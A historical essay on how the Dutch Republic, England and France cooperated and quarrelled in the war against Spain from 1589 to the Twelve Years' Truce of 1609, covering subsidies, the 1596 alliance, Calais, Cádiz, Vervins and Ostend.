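The Dutch gave Henry money, munitions and ships. In August 1589 his envoy asked for a subsidy, and they granted 100,000 florins (about £10,000). The French ambassador, Buzanval, later argued that every thousand they spent in France saved them millions at home, because Parma's army would otherwise be in the Netherlands. They sent six warships and two smaller vessels to Brittany without argument, since Holland and Zeeland had trade to protect there. Early in 1592 Count Philip of Nassau took 2,000 of their best soldiers to Rouen. Maurice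 could arrange this quickly because the States General, which might have objected, was not in session. Illness and desertion soon thinned this force too, and it had no effect on the outcome at Rouen.

Henry and Elizabeth wanted the Dutch to attack in Flanders or Artois, near the French border, where Parma could not have ignored them. Elizabeth pressed for such an attack in September 1590. The States replied enthusiastically but instead attacked some forts in northern Brabant, which, as Purton remarks, would not draw any soldiers away from France. In 1591 they refused to let a German army hired for Henry march through their territory towards the Channel, although Maurice liked the plan, because they remembered the harm Casimir's Germans had done them in 1578. The siege of Geertruidenberg was the only Dutch siege that seriously disrupted Spanish operations in France, and it did so by accident,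 since Holland had wanted the town for its own reasons.

Buzanval complained in October 1592 that Maurice's successes were making the Dutch forget the French war. He had encouraged this himself by arguing that Henry was keeping the Spaniards busy, which implied that the Dutch could safely concentrate on their own frontier.

### Henry becomes a Catholic

Early in 1593 the League's deputies met in Paris to choose a king. Philip's ambassadors proposed Isabella, but many deputies did not want a foreign ruler, and in June the Parlement of Paris, the kingdom's highest law court, upheld the Salic law. On 25 July Henry converted to Catholicism at Saint-Denis, outside the city, and then agreed a truce with the League.

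Henry's conversion removed the one objection to him that most French Catholics shared. League governors and cities could now submit without betraying their religion, and Henry encouraged them with pardons, offices and large payments. Lyon, Orléans and Bourges submitted in early 1594. Henry was crowned at Chartres on 27 February 1594 and entered Paris on 22 March. The Spanish garrison marched out the same day.

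Henry's Protestant allies were alarmed at first. The Dutch feared that a Catholic Henry would make peace with Spain, and told their new envoy, Lieven Calvart, to persuade him that attacking Artois and Hainaut was the best way to secure his throne. Henry was already willing, since a war against Philip would unite more Frenchmen than a civil war would. He offered to invade Artois in the spring of 1594 if the Dutch would besiege an important town at the same time, and suggested Dunkirk. They promised a "notable" siege but chose Groningen, at the opposite end of the Netherlands from Artois. Purton observes that each ally wanted the other to provide the diversion.

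Henry feared that the Dutch might accept the peace offers of Archduke Ernest, Philip's new governor in Brussels. In May he asked the Dutch for troops instead of money, partly to commit them to his side. They agreed because Calvart assured them that Henry was unlikely to need the men that year. After Groningen fell, Maurice was about to besiege Grol, near the German border, when Buzanval demanded the troops at once. Maurice had to send them and give up the siege. In November Philip of Nassau led them round Spanish territory to join the Duke of Bouillon, a Huguenot commander, for a campaign in Luxembourg.

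By then the League was no longer a serious rival for the throne. Mayenne held out in Burgundy and Mercoeur in Brittany, both relying on Spanish help, and Philip had to do more and more of the fighting in France with his own soldiers.

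## The war of three allies, 1595–1598

Henry IV declared war on Philip in January 1595. Their armies had been fighting in France for years, but Philip's soldiers had been there to support the Catholic League, and Henry had been putting down a rebellion. Now that most of the League had submitted, an open war with Spain would unite Catholics and Huguenots and make Mayenne and Mercoeur look like servants of a foreign enemy. The declaration also reassured Henry's Protestant allies. Motley (2004), in *History of the United Netherlands, 1595-96*, gives Dutch diplomacy much of the credit for the declaration, though Henry had been offering to attack Artois since the previous spring and needed little persuading.

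That summer Henry recovered Burgundy. In September the pope absolved him, which took away the remaining Leaguers' best excuse for resisting him, and Mayenne made peace early in 1596. Henry did badly in the north, where the Spaniards took Doullens in the summer of 1595 and Cambrai in October. Black (1914), drawing on English and French archives in *Elizabeth & Henry IV*, explains that the people of Picardy were so tired of war that whole districts went over to the Spaniards after a defeat.

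### Elizabeth's price

Elizabeth had brought her troops home from Brittany after the capture of Crozon. When Henry asked for help again in August 1595, she replied that she would send men only if he let them into the garrison of Calais. The town faced Dover, England had held it until 1558, and she had just learned that Henry wanted Dutch soldiers to defend it. She also wanted security for the money he owed her, which Black considers a sensible precaution because Henry's Catholic councillors disliked the English alliance and might refuse to pay debts he had run up as a Protestant fighting for his crown.

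Henry refused. His envoy, Loménie, made matters worse that autumn by telling Elizabeth that she could have saved Cambrai if she had cared to, and he went home complaining of insults. Sir Henry Unton then went to France to repair the damage and reported that fewer than six royal councillors opposed a peace with Spain. The treasury was deep in debt, taxes had brought the people close to revolt, and a cardinal was on his way from Rome to arrange a truce. Only the Huguenots wanted to fight on. The king needed every soldier he could find while the war lasted, and the Huguenots expected his Catholic councillors to restrict them once it ended.

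Unton's reports worried Elizabeth because Philip, if at peace with France, could turn on England and Ireland. In February 1596, two months before Calais fell, she wrote to Henry offering the talks on a joint war that she had previously refused. But she was also recalling English soldiers from Dutch service for an attack on the Spanish coast. The Dutch, now short of men, called back the troops they had lent to Henry. Black blames her decision to recall the soldiers for giving the Spaniards their chance in Picardy.

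### The loss of Calais

Archduke Albert, a cardinal and Philip's nephew, became governor in Brussels that February. He had 1.1 million florins a month for the first nine months of the year, nearly the Army of Flanders' estimated monthly cost in 1574. He could field 15,000 infantry and 3,000 cavalry. Henry was besieging La Fère, a Spanish base in Picardy. Instead of relieving it, Albert sent 4,000 men to Calais under Rosne, a French Leaguer who knew the country.

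In the second week of April Rosne seized the bridge on the landward side of Calais and the Risban, the fort that commanded its harbour. The governor had inherited his post from an uncle and neglected the fort's defences. He gave up the town, withdrew to the citadel, and agreed to surrender that too unless help came within six days. Maurice arrived by sea from Zeeland on 17 April with fifteen companies, but the town had surrendered that day and no ship could get past the guns of the Risban.

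The Earl of Essex was at Dover with the army for the expedition against Spain, which Motley puts at 6,000 men and Henry's envoy Sancy at more than twice that. Elizabeth held it back while Sir Robert Sidney crossed to Boulogne to ask Henry for possession of Calais in return for saving it. Henry answered that he would rather see the Spaniards take it. Sidney suggested that she might keep it only for her lifetime, and then only for a year, which made Henry angrier still. Sancy explained to Elizabeth that France could retake by force a town its enemy had captured, but if Henry ceded the town to her, he could recover it only by making a second enemy.

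Elizabeth ordered Essex to embark, then cancelled the order when Sidney returned with nothing. On 26 April London learned that the Spaniards had stormed the citadel. Sancy claimed that the English could have relieved it within five hours, and Black agrees. That seems optimistic, because the Risban fort had already stopped Maurice. But two or three hundred men from Boulogne reached the citadel at low tide by wading and swimming past the fort, so a larger force landing nearby might at least have prolonged the defence.

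### The talks at Greenwich

Philip now had a harbour opposite Dover, and Londoners were furious with those who had delayed Essex. Henry sent the Duke of Bouillon and Guillaume du Vair to join Sancy in England. They wanted a full alliance to replace the loans Henry had relied on so far. Talks opened at Greenwich on 7 May.

Lord Burghley, who led the English negotiators, asked what Elizabeth would gain. He said she had already lent Henry 1.5 million crowns and needed her soldiers in Ireland, where the Earl of Tyrone had rebelled and was seeking Spanish help. The French replied that Henry's ships could help protect her from invasion. Burghley asked where the ships were. When Sancy named La Rochelle, Bordeaux and Saint-Malo, Burghley pointed out that Henry did not control those ports.

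The main difficulty was the danger of a separate peace. The French warned that without English help Henry would have to make peace with Philip, who could then use his whole strength against England and the Dutch. Burghley feared that Henry would use an English alliance to get better terms from Philip and then make peace anyway. Both fears were reasonable, and together they gave Elizabeth a reason to offer Henry little more than enough to keep him fighting. Burghley proposed 3,000 men at Henry's expense. The envoys prepared to leave, but Elizabeth called them back.

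Du Vair suspected that Elizabeth felt free to be cool because she might offer Philip Flushing in exchange for Calais. Black rejects this because the English garrison could not have held Flushing for a day against the will of the Dutch, and a rumour of such an exchange would have given them grounds to take the town back. He attributes her reluctance mainly to her fear of a Spanish landing in Ireland.

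### Two treaties

The negotiators produced a public treaty and a set of secret articles that cancelled much of it. Black dates the public treaty to 24 May 1596, which matches the English old-style date of 14 May in the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies catalogue entry *Treaty of confederacy and alliance betwixt Henry IV, King of France*. Motley gives 26 May. The Dutch joined the alliance that autumn on separate terms.

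| Agreement | Soldiers for Henry | Length of service | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public treaty, May 1596 | 4,000 English | Six months | Picardy, Normandy and nearby districts |
| Secret articles | 2,000 English | Four months | Boulogne and Montreuil, or elsewhere in Picardy if Henry came there in person |
| Dutch accession, October 1596 | 4,000 in Dutch pay | All year | To return if most of the Spanish army invaded the republic |

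Motley had little patience with Elizabeth, so his version of the treaties needs checking. He is right about the number of English soldiers. He quotes Villeroy, Henry's secretary of state, who described both contracts and explained that the first was meant to give the league "credit and reputation". Black, working from the archives, gives the same figures.

Motley and Black differ over the details of the public treaty. In Motley's version, the 4,000 men were to serve for six months of every year, no more than fifty leagues from Boulogne, and Henry was to repay their wages and send four nobles to England as hostages. Black describes a single term of six months in English pay, within fifty miles of Boulogne, and 20,000 crowns that Elizabeth expected back in September. Piero Duodo, the Venetian ambassador in Paris, whose letters are in British History Online's *Venice*, put the cost of Henry's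 forces at 200,000 crowns a month. At that rate, the 20,000 crowns would have paid for about three days.

Motley places the promise not to make a separate peace in the public treaty. Black traces it to an agreement of 1593, in which Elizabeth and Henry promised to fight Philip as long as he was at war with either of them. The negotiators of 1596 expressly kept that agreement in force. In both accounts Henry had promised not to make peace without Elizabeth's consent, and Black thinks she cared more about this promise than about sending troops.

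### Why the allies published the larger number

The figure of 4,000 was partly meant to mislead Philip. According to Black, Burghley wanted Spain to believe that England and France were as close as ever, and wanted to back up the Huguenots' claim that Protestant Europe still supported their Catholic king. Henry and Elizabeth also hoped to recruit other governments. A ruler who believed that Elizabeth was sending 4,000 men would be more willing to join, and might base his own contribution on hers.

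Motley calls the public treaty a decoy and the Dutch its chief victims, since they matched the 4,000 men that Elizabeth had no intention of sending. Under the secret articles she owed only 2,000 men for four months. That would cost about 80,000 florins at the Dutch estimate from 1585 of ten florins a month for a foot soldier, while the Dutch undertook to pay 450,000 florins a year.

The Dutch may not have been fooled about the number of English troops. Duodo, the Venetian ambassador, wrote from Paris on 8 June that a minister had described the English reinforcements as "very feeble", and a week later that Bouillon and Sancy had brought back only 2,000 infantry. If he knew the true number within three weeks, the Dutch could have discovered it before October. Their envoy Calvart had gone to England with the French mission and was on close terms with Henry. The Dutch also had good reasons to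 join the alliance whatever the number was.

Elizabeth did not keep even to the secret terms. She sent no troops until October, citing plague in Picardy. By then the six months of the public treaty were almost over, and she claimed she no longer had to pay the men. In September she had demanded her 20,000 crowns, and when Henry could not raise the money she declared he had broken the treaty.

### The Dutch join and the Germans stay out

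At Greenwich the English had tried to keep the Dutch out of the league. They regarded the provinces as under Elizabeth's protection, with no policy separate from hers, and Burghley objected to any wording that might invite "peoples" or "states" to join. Elizabeth eventually let the French add "orders or estates" to the list of princes. The States General joined at The Hague on 31 October 1596.

Henry promised the Dutch an offensive war in Artois and Hainaut, which they had wanted from him since 1593. They also asked for a clause forbidding England and France to make peace without their consent, but their allies refused it.

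The Dutch gained diplomatic standing. IALS's *Treaty of alliance and league between Henry IV, King of France* lists the United Provinces as a party with the king and the queen, and historians often treat this treaty as the first formal recognition of the republic by other states. Duodo had reported in June, before the treaty, that Elizabeth used to make the Dutch envoys address her on their knees, as if they were her subjects, but had received them as ambassadors of a sovereign prince since the fleet left for Spain. Henry was doing the same. But Elizabeth still had garrisons in two of the republic's ports, and Philip still regarded its leaders as rebels.

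Henry sent an agent named Ancel to the German princes, who had turned down a similar proposal from Elizabeth in 1585. Lutherans and Calvinists were still quarrelling, and the emperor, Rudolf II, did not want his princes making treaties with foreign powers. Philip had his own agent, the Admiral of Aragon, at work in Germany. The Turks also seemed much more dangerous to the Germans than Philip did. In October 1596 the Sultan led an army in person against the emperor's troops in Hungary, and both sides suffered terrible losses. The Ottomans, who had helped the Dutch in the 1570s by drawing Philip's money to the Mediterranean, were now helping Philip by keeping the Germans busy in the east.

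### Cádiz and two more armadas

England and the Dutch had planned their attack on the Spanish coast before the league existed. Elizabeth agreed to temporarily stop pressing the Dutch for repayment. In return they supplied 24 warships, at an estimated cost of 512,796 florins for five months, and let her take 2,200 English veterans in Dutch pay. The joint commanders, Essex and Lord Admiral Howard, published a declaration in several languages that accused Philip of preparing to invade England and warned neutral ships to leave his ports. Elizabeth had recently remarked that she and Philip were not formally at war, but the document came close to a declaration of war.

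The fleet reached Cádiz on the last day of June 1596. The next day the allies captured two of the four great galleons in the harbour, and the other two ran aground and burned. Essex's men took the city that day, and the citadel surrendered the following morning. A merchant fleet bound for the Indies, with cargo worth an estimated 12 million ducats, was also in the bay. The allies wanted two million ducats to spare the ships, but the Duke of Medina Sidonia, who had commanded the Armada, ordered his men to burn them.

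Motley counts 32 ships burned at Cádiz and believes Philip lost at least a third of his effective navy there. That fraction is probably too high, since many of the ships must have been merchantmen and Philip still sent out more than a hundred vessels that autumn.

Essex wanted to keep Cádiz and exchange it for Calais. The Dutch offered to land supplies for 2,000 men for two months, but Howard would not go beyond the Queen's orders. The allies plundered and burned the city, then sailed away. They collected about 500,000 ducats and took hostages for another 500,000. The Dutch complained that the English had cheated them out of their share, and merchants in Amsterdam and Middelburg discovered that they had owned goods worth up to 300,000 florins in the ruined city.

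The expedition also took away the English veterans and their commander, Sir Francis Vere, and without them the Dutch could not field an army at home in 1596. In August Albert took back Hulst, which Maurice had captured in 1591.

Philip struck back in October. According to Motley, he sent 128 ships towards Ireland with 14,000 infantry and 3,000 cavalry, and ordered them to seize Milford Haven in Wales if the weather forced them onto that coast. A storm sank about forty of the ships and drowned 5,000 men. Black cites an English report that 52 ships and more than 4,000 soldiers were lost off Cape Finisterre. A year later, while Essex was looking for treasure ships around the Azores, Philip sent another fleet towards Cornwall, and storms scattered it too. The raid on Cádiz had therefore not removed the danger of invasion, although it may have delayed the first fleet until the autumn gales.

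### The default of 1596

In November 1596 Philip suspended payment on his asientos for the last time. He rescheduled seven million ducats, about 65 percent of a year's revenue. In 1575 he had owed twice as much on far lower revenue. Under the settlement of 1597 he turned two-thirds of the debt into juros paying 5 percent and exchanged the rest for juros at full value. Drelichman and Voth calculate that the bankers recovered 80 percent of what he owed them, compared with 62 percent after the previous default.

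The disaster at Cádiz no doubt worsened Philip's shortage of cash, but silver receipts had already fallen in the preceding years. The default came at a bad time for Albert, whose monthly allowance had been promised only until the end of September. By early 1597 his forces were in such disorder that he had no plans to attack France.

### Amiens and Maurice's campaign

In March 1597 Portocarrero, the Spanish governor of Doullens, captured Amiens in a surprise attack, using soldiers disguised as peasants to get through the gate. The city was the capital of Picardy, and Henry had stored his artillery there. His court was celebrating mid-Lent when the news arrived.

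Henry sent a messenger to London with the offer he had refused to make a year earlier. Elizabeth could hold Calais as a pledge for her loans if she recaptured it and also sent 4,000 to 6,000 men to help him retake Amiens. She declined because she could not pay for two sieges while the war in Ireland was consuming her revenue. She left her 2,000 soldiers in France and suggested she might double their number if Henry could guarantee their pay. He replied that he would have to make peace as best he could, but would try to provide for her in the negotiations.

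Henry then gathered a large army and besieged Amiens himself. Albert spent the summer assembling a relief force and marched in September, but he could not break through Henry's lines. History of War's *Treaty of Vervins, 2 May 1598* dates the city's surrender to 25 September.

In January, two months before the Spaniards took Amiens, Maurice's cavalry had destroyed a royal force at Turnhout in Brabant. In August, while Albert's best troops were on their way to France, Maurice moved to the Rhine and captured Rheinberg and Moers. He then turned north to Grol, which surrendered a few days after the Spanish garrison at Amiens did. By the middle of November he had also taken Bredevoort, Oldenzaal and Lingen.

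For years Henry and the Dutch had each wanted the other to keep the Spaniards occupied. In 1597 the war in France did this for the Dutch, though Albert went to Picardy because of Portocarrero's raid, not because of any agreement among the allies. His absence allowed Maurice to take the towns on the Rhine and begin the siege of Grol. Maurice made his later captures after Amiens had fallen and Albert was free to return, but by then Albert's army was unpaid and exhausted, and Maurice could move his guns from one small garrison to the next before relief arrived.

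### Henry's talks and the peace of Vervins

Henry had been discussing peace with La Balvena, one of Albert's agents, since November 1596, weeks after the Dutch joined the league. They first met secretly at Rouen at three in the morning. Henry said he wanted a peace that included England and the Dutch. La Balvena answered that Philip would never make peace with rebels unless they accepted Catholicism as their only religion. They met again in the following weeks, and at the end of December Albert sent Henry a suit of blue armour from Antwerp.

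Motley presents all this as treachery, but his own evidence is more favourable to Henry, who kept asking for a general peace and said he would sign nothing that left Elizabeth out. Henry had also been warning the English since 1595 that he would come to terms with Philip if they did not help him. But he begged La Balvena to keep the meetings secret, especially from the Huguenots, so he knew what his allies would think of them.

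Philip was not yet ready to compromise in the summer of 1596. According to the papal ambassador in Madrid, the Spaniards thought that American treasure would let them wear the French down. Duodo believed that Henry could not negotiate with dignity, having just lost Calais and the nearby town of Ardres. By the autumn of 1597 both kings had changed their minds. Henry had recovered Amiens. Philip had defaulted on his debts and was seriously ill, and he wanted to leave his son a kingdom at peace. He also intended to give the Low Countries to his daughter Isabella, who was to marry Albert.

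History of War dates Philip's formal approach to October 1597. Henry's representatives met Albert's at Vervins, near the frontier, early in 1598. Sir Robert Cecil, Burghley's son, and Oldenbarnevelt went to France that spring to persuade Henry to continue the war, but they could offer him nothing as valuable as the territory Philip was prepared to return. The two sides signed on 2 May. Philip gave back Calais, Ardres and his other conquests in Picardy, as well as Blavet in Brittany. Henry abandoned his claim to Cambrai, but he had recovered Calais without giving it to Elizabeth. In effect, the two sides returned to the peace they had made in 1559.

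The triple alliance lasted eighteen months. Its members never assembled the joint army they had announced, and no other state joined. Even without the treaty, Henry would have had to fight for Amiens, and Maurice had already been capturing towns for years. The alliance mattered most in the spring of 1597, when Henry had lost his artillery and many of his councillors wanted peace. Dutch money and the English troops already in France made it easier for him to keep fighting, and his siege of Amiens then kept Albert away from the Rhine. If Henry had made peace that spring, Maurice would have faced the main Spanish army in August.

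The peacemakers at Vervins had given England and the Dutch the option of joining the settlement, but neither did. History of War interprets the option as a way round Henry's promise not to make peace without his allies, although the Dutch had asked for such a promise in 1596 and failed to get it. Henry, who owed money to both allies, soon began sending subsidies to the Dutch.

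## The sponsors leave and Spain accepts a truce, 1598–1609

After Henry made peace with Spain at Vervins, Elizabeth had to decide whether to do the same, and the Dutch had to persuade her to go on fighting. Motley's *History of the United Netherlands, 1598* describes the embassy they had sent to dissuade Henry, and Henry's proposal that they make Maurice their sovereign. The envoys went on to England, where Elizabeth demanded that the Dutch repay what she had spent on them.

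### Elizabeth's bill

Under the treaty of Nonsuch, the Dutch did not have to repay Elizabeth until the war ended. But they were much richer than in 1585, and she could now threaten to make peace without them. Her officials had been preparing her claim for repayment for years. Thomas Bodley, her envoy at The Hague, had to examine both sides' accounts and ensure repayment, according to Lives and Letters' *The end of Nonsuch*.

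The States sent a second embassy, and in August 1598 the two governments agreed to fix the Dutch debt at £800,000. The Dutch would pay half of it at £30,000 a year while the war lasted and settle the rest after a peace. They also took over the wages of the English soldiers in the field and promised to help if Spain invaded England. Elizabeth kept the cautionary towns and went on paying their garrisons. At the rates of 1585, the field troops would have cost her about £96,000 a year at full strength and the garrisons about £14,000. On paper, the Dutch alliance had been one of her largest expenses and now brought in a small surplus.

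Her councillors were meanwhile arguing about whether to keep fighting. Lord Buckhurst, who had tried to avoid pressing peace on the Dutch in 1587, now favoured it and tried without success to persuade Oldenbarnevelt. The Earl of Essex warned that the Spaniards did not intend a "trew peace". William Camden, a historian of the time, relates that Burghley answered Essex by showing him the psalm in which bloodthirsty men do not live out half their days. Burghley died that August, and Elizabeth had Essex executed for rebellion in 1601.

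The argument soon spread beyond the council. Gajda (2009), in *Debating War and Peace in Late Elizabethan England*, traces it through manuscript treatises and Dutch pamphlets in English translation. She argues that the two sides also disagreed about whether the Dutch had been entitled to renounce Philip. Anyone who still regarded them as his subjects could propose returning them to him on good terms. One proposal, recorded in a set of notes, was to confirm the privileges they had held under Charles V and give them a Council of State of natives only, which was close to what Elizabeth had wanted in 1577. By then the Dutch had governed themselves for almost twenty years and had no interest in such terms.

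English and Spanish envoys met at Boulogne in 1600, but they could not agree on whose monarch took precedence and went home.

### Kinsale and the peace of 1604

Spain was now helping rebels in Ireland, as Elizabeth had helped the Dutch. The Earl of Tyrone's rebellion had spread from Ulster, in the north, over much of the island, and Philip II had encouraged it with money and weapons. In 1599 Essex took the largest army Elizabeth ever sent to Ireland and came home without a victory. Like Philip in the Low Countries, she was paying to garrison a hostile country while a foreign enemy spent much less to help the rebels.

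Philip III, who had succeeded his father in September 1598, sent troops as well. In the autumn of 1601 Don Juan del Águila, who had commanded the Spanish force in Brittany, landed with about 3,500 Spaniards at Kinsale, on the south coast. Archduke Albert had been besieging the Dutch-held port of Ostend since July, and Purton finds that the news from Kinsale ruled out any further English aid. Instead, Elizabeth's agent at The Hague asked the States to send her provisions and money.

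But Águila had landed at the opposite end of Ireland from Tyrone's main strength, and the English besieged him. Tyrone had to march the length of the country in midwinter to relieve him. On Christmas Eve 1601, by the English calendar, the English routed the Irish army outside the town. Águila surrendered a few days later in return for passage home. Tyrone fought on until March 1603, when he submitted without knowing that Elizabeth had died the week before.

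Spain had sent a force too small to win by itself and too far from its ally to help much. The Irish also had no equivalent of Holland, whose towns could raise taxes and receive supplies by sea however badly a campaign went. The policy worked better as a diversion, because the Irish war had drained Elizabeth's treasury since the mid-1590s and limited what she could do for Henry and the Dutch.

Her successor, James VI of Scotland, had never been at war with Spain and saw no reason to start. His ministers negotiated in London with envoys from Philip III and from the Archdukes Albert and Isabella, the married couple to whom Philip II had transferred the Low Countries. The two sides signed a treaty in August 1604. James promised to stop helping the Dutch, but he did not hand over the cautionary towns, and English volunteers continued to serve in the Dutch army. Spain gave up its demand that James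 tolerate Catholics. Each king also promised not to support the other's rebels. When Tyrone fled to the continent in 1607, Philip III gave him a pension but no army.

Parker records that the talks almost failed over English voyages to the East and West Indies, which Spain and Portugal claimed. Spain's chief negotiator called this the most important and difficult point. The treaty does not mention the voyages, so each side could go on claiming to be right.

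### Henry pays for a war he will not join

Henry IV still gave the Dutch money. The peace of Vervins barred him from helping Philip's enemies, but he owed the Dutch money from the 1590s and could present what he sent them as repayment. The first instalment for 1601 was 150,000 florins. For 1602 he raised the yearly sum to 300,000 écus, roughly £100,000, close to what Elizabeth had agreed to spend in the autumn of 1585. He sent another 100,000 écus at the end of January 1603 and let the Dutch recruit secretly in France. In July 1603 James agreed that Henry could deduct a third of these payments from his debt to the English crown.

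Spain knew about the French payments, but contemporaries disagreed about whether such payments were an act of war. *Subsidies, diplomacy, and state formation* notes that some rulers listed them among their grounds for war and that some peace treaties expressly banned them. Some writers, however, held that a prince could give presents to whomever he liked. Philip III would have gained little by treating the payments as an act of war, because a French army in Flanders would have hurt him far more than French money did.

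Henry kept letting the Dutch envoy, François Aerssen, hope that he would soon re-enter the war, but Purton thinks he was toying with his allies. Henry wrote to his ambassador in England that he could resist Spain better in peace than in war. He had just fought the Duke of Savoy, there were tax revolts in France, and in 1602 he discovered that Marshal Biron, one of his best generals, was conspiring with Spain. Aerssen wrote bitterly that the king could watch his enemies being ruined without getting involved.

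In the summer of 1601, during the siege of Ostend, Henry urged the English to send a large force to Flanders. He travelled to Calais, apparently hoping that the province would ask for his protection if the siege collapsed. Elizabeth took him at his word, and her envoys proposed an invasion by 10,000 French, 6,000 more English and 8,000 Dutch troops. Henry hastily explained that they had misunderstood him. He also feared that Elizabeth would leave the war as soon as he re-entered it. The next year he told Aerssen that the Dutch should first conquer the ports of Flanders, and that he would decide what to do after that.

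He therefore wanted the Dutch to be strong enough to keep Spain occupied. But by early 1603, their successes in the Indies had made him wonder whether they might grow rich and powerful enough to threaten all their neighbours, as he wrote to his ambassador in Venice.

### Three years at Ostend

Ostend was the last Dutch port on the Flemish coast. In 1600 Maurice invaded Flanders and beat Albert at Nieuwpoort, a few miles down the coast, but went home without taking a town. When Albert planned to besiege Ostend the following summer, several of his officers objected that this would leave the Dutch free to capture more valuable places. As they had warned, Maurice took Rheinberg that August while Albert was digging in.

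By the usual standards of the time, Albert should have given up that autumn. He reportedly had 7,000 sick in hospital by September 1601, and he could not close the harbour, through which 108 ships brought men and supplies in February 1602 alone. But a group of Flemish bishops offered him more money and urged him to continue, and Madrid later told him that retreat would make the Dutch too proud to accept a reasonable peace.

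Albert nearly took Ostend in December 1601, when bad weather kept ships out and the English governor, Sir Francis Vere, had only 2,000 fit men left. Vere pretended to discuss surrender until a thousand reinforcements arrived. In January Albert ordered an assault and lost perhaps 2,000 men.

Defending Ostend now cost the Dutch as much as a whole campaign had in earlier years, and they still had to pay for a field army. In 1602 the States assembled their largest army yet, 19,000 foot and 5,400 horse, to march through Brabant and relieve the town from inland. William Louis of Nassau warned that the army could not feed itself so deep in enemy country. Purton thinks the plan was political, because Oldenbarnevelt had to show Henry and Elizabeth that the States were trying to save Ostend. The army set out with 3,000 wagons, and by one estimate it cost nearly 100,000 florins a day. At that rate Henry's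 payment for the year would have lasted nine or ten days. Spanish troops blocked the road near Tienen, and Maurice turned back and besieged Grave instead.

Grave surrendered in September 1602. The Spanish army sent to save it had not been paid, and about 3,000 of its men mutinied and seized the town of Hoogstraten. The Dutch made a truce with them there. Elizabeth was annoyed that Maurice had used her reinforcements so far from Flanders, and for a town that belonged to his own family.

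Ambrogio Spinola, a Genoese nobleman with no experience of command, took over the siege of Ostend in the autumn of 1603. He came from a banking family and could borrow on his own credit when the king's money was late. Ostend surrendered in September 1604. By then the town was rubble, and a month earlier Maurice had captured Sluis, a better port a short distance up the coast.

### Spinola crosses the Rhine

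Now at peace with France and England, Spain could concentrate on the Dutch for the first time since Parma's campaigns of the 1580s. Spinola crossed the Rhine in 1605 and took Oldenzaal and Lingen, and in 1606 he took Lochem, Grol and Rheinberg. Maurice had captured all of these except Lochem in 1597, when Albert's best troops were in Picardy. Spain's recapture of them is good evidence of how much the French war had helped him.

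The Dutch responded with a line of small forts and blockhouses along the IJssel from the Zuider Zee, the inland sea north of Amsterdam, to Nijmegen, and from there west to Tiel. They built it of earth and wood to save money. Parker credits the line with holding back both offensives. The main towns behind it had modern bastions by then.

Spinola had taken a number of border towns but had not reached Holland, which provided most of the money for the Dutch army. Spain had enlarged its own army for this offensive, and the money ran out. After the campaign of 1606 several thousand soldiers mutinied for their back pay, and Spinola could not mount another attack.

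In April 1607 the Archdukes agreed to a ceasefire on land. Later that month a Dutch fleet destroyed a Spanish one at anchor off Gibraltar. In November Philip III suspended payments to his bankers, as his father had done in 1596. The shortage of money behind this default had probably caused the ceasefire seven months earlier. The same shortage made it very hard for Philip to reject the agreement, although he was appalled by how much Albert had conceded.

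### Why Spain had gone on

Almost from the start, Spain's leaders had doubted they could win. In May 1574, after only two years of war in Holland, Philip II wrote that the loss of the Low Countries was about as certain as anything could be. Parker's first explanation for why Philip and his son fought for another three decades is religion and reputation.

Philip II wrote in 1562, before the revolt began, that if heretics prevailed in northern Europe they would all turn on him and his lands. His ministers expected a successful revolt in the Low Countries to encourage others elsewhere in the monarchy. They considered reputation a practical matter, because other rulers and Spain's own subjects judged its power by whether it could protect the Catholic Church. A concession on worship would therefore have violated the king's conscience and damaged his standing. The Dutch asked for freedom of worship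 at every round of talks, and each round stalled on that demand.

By the 1600s trade had become a third reason. Dutch ships had long sailed to Spain and Portugal, with only short interruptions, even during the war. From the 1580s they also sailed directly to Philip's overseas empires. Between 1598 and 1605, according to Parker, an average of 150 ships a year went to the Caribbean, 25 to West Africa, 20 to Brazil and 10 to the Far East. In 1602 the Dutch merged their competing eastern companies into one East India Company, which attacked Portuguese bases as well as trading. It took Amboina, in the Moluccas, in 1605. Spain could no longer end the war simply by giving up the northern provinces, because the Dutch now threatened its overseas possessions.

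### The truce

Father Jan Neyen, a Franciscan friar and convert from Protestantism, carried the first proposals to The Hague. The Dutch refused to negotiate unless the Archdukes first treated them as representatives of a free country, and Albert agreed, with reservations. The peace conference opened at The Hague in February 1608.

Henry and James both sent mediators. The French delegation, under Pierre Jeannin, was more influential because Henry was still paying the Dutch. Motley writes in *History of the United Netherlands, 1607* that James wanted the States to go back to Spain. That is hard to reconcile with the defensive league James signed with them in 1608, a few months after Henry signed a similar one. Neither king wanted to fight for the Dutch, but both promised help if Spain broke a peace.

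The negotiators could not agree on religion or trade. Spain wanted public worship for Catholics in the republic and an end to Dutch voyages to the Indies. The States General replied that they would continue those voyages in peace, truce or war. Oldenbarnevelt pointed to the treaty of 1604, which had left out the same question. Philip was unwilling to give up his monopoly permanently or to keep fighting in the Low Countries for the sake of Portugal's eastern trade. The talks broke up in August, and the mediators proposed a long truce instead of a peace.

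Maurice opposed a truce because he wanted to fight on until Spain recognised the republic without conditions. Amsterdam and Delft opposed it because they feared for their trade, and Zeeland because it made money from capturing Spanish ships. The two sides nevertheless signed a twelve-year truce at Antwerp on 9 April 1609.

| Question | What the truce provided |
|---|---|
| Independence | Spain treated the provinces as free for twelve years; the Dutch text reads as full recognition, the French text only as if they were free |
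| Territory | Each side kept what it held |
| Religion | No toleration for Catholics in the north or Protestants in the south |
| The Scheldt | The Dutch lifted their blockade of the Flemish coast but kept the river closed to Antwerp's sea trade |
| The Indies | The text does not mention them, and fighting there continued |

The Dutch had got most of what they wanted, but only for a limited time. Other governments now received their envoys as ambassadors. Overseas, the Dutch seized Jakarta in 1619 and continued to expand their trade with Brazil and West Africa.

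Dutch expansion led Spain not to renew the truce. In 1621 Philip III insisted that the Dutch open the Scheldt and withdraw from the Indies, but set aside religion and sovereignty. The war resumed that year. The Count-Duke of Olivares, chief minister to Philip's son, later claimed that religion alone had prevented renewal, which Parker believes is false.

### The debt, the settlement and the new rival

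The truce also made the second half of the Dutch debt to England payable. The Dutch still owed about £600,000 in 1616. James was short of money, and his garrisons used up much of what the Dutch paid him each year, so he gave back Flushing, Brill and Rammekens for a little over £200,000. England thereby lost its hold over two of the most important Dutch harbours.

France went back to war with Spain in 1635, this time in alliance with the Dutch, and the two agreed to divide the Spanish Netherlands if they conquered them. In 1640 Catalonia and Portugal both rebelled against Philip IV. The Army of Flanders had been receiving almost 4 million crowns a year, but by 1643 it was receiving only 1.5 million. That May the French destroyed much of the army at Rocroi.

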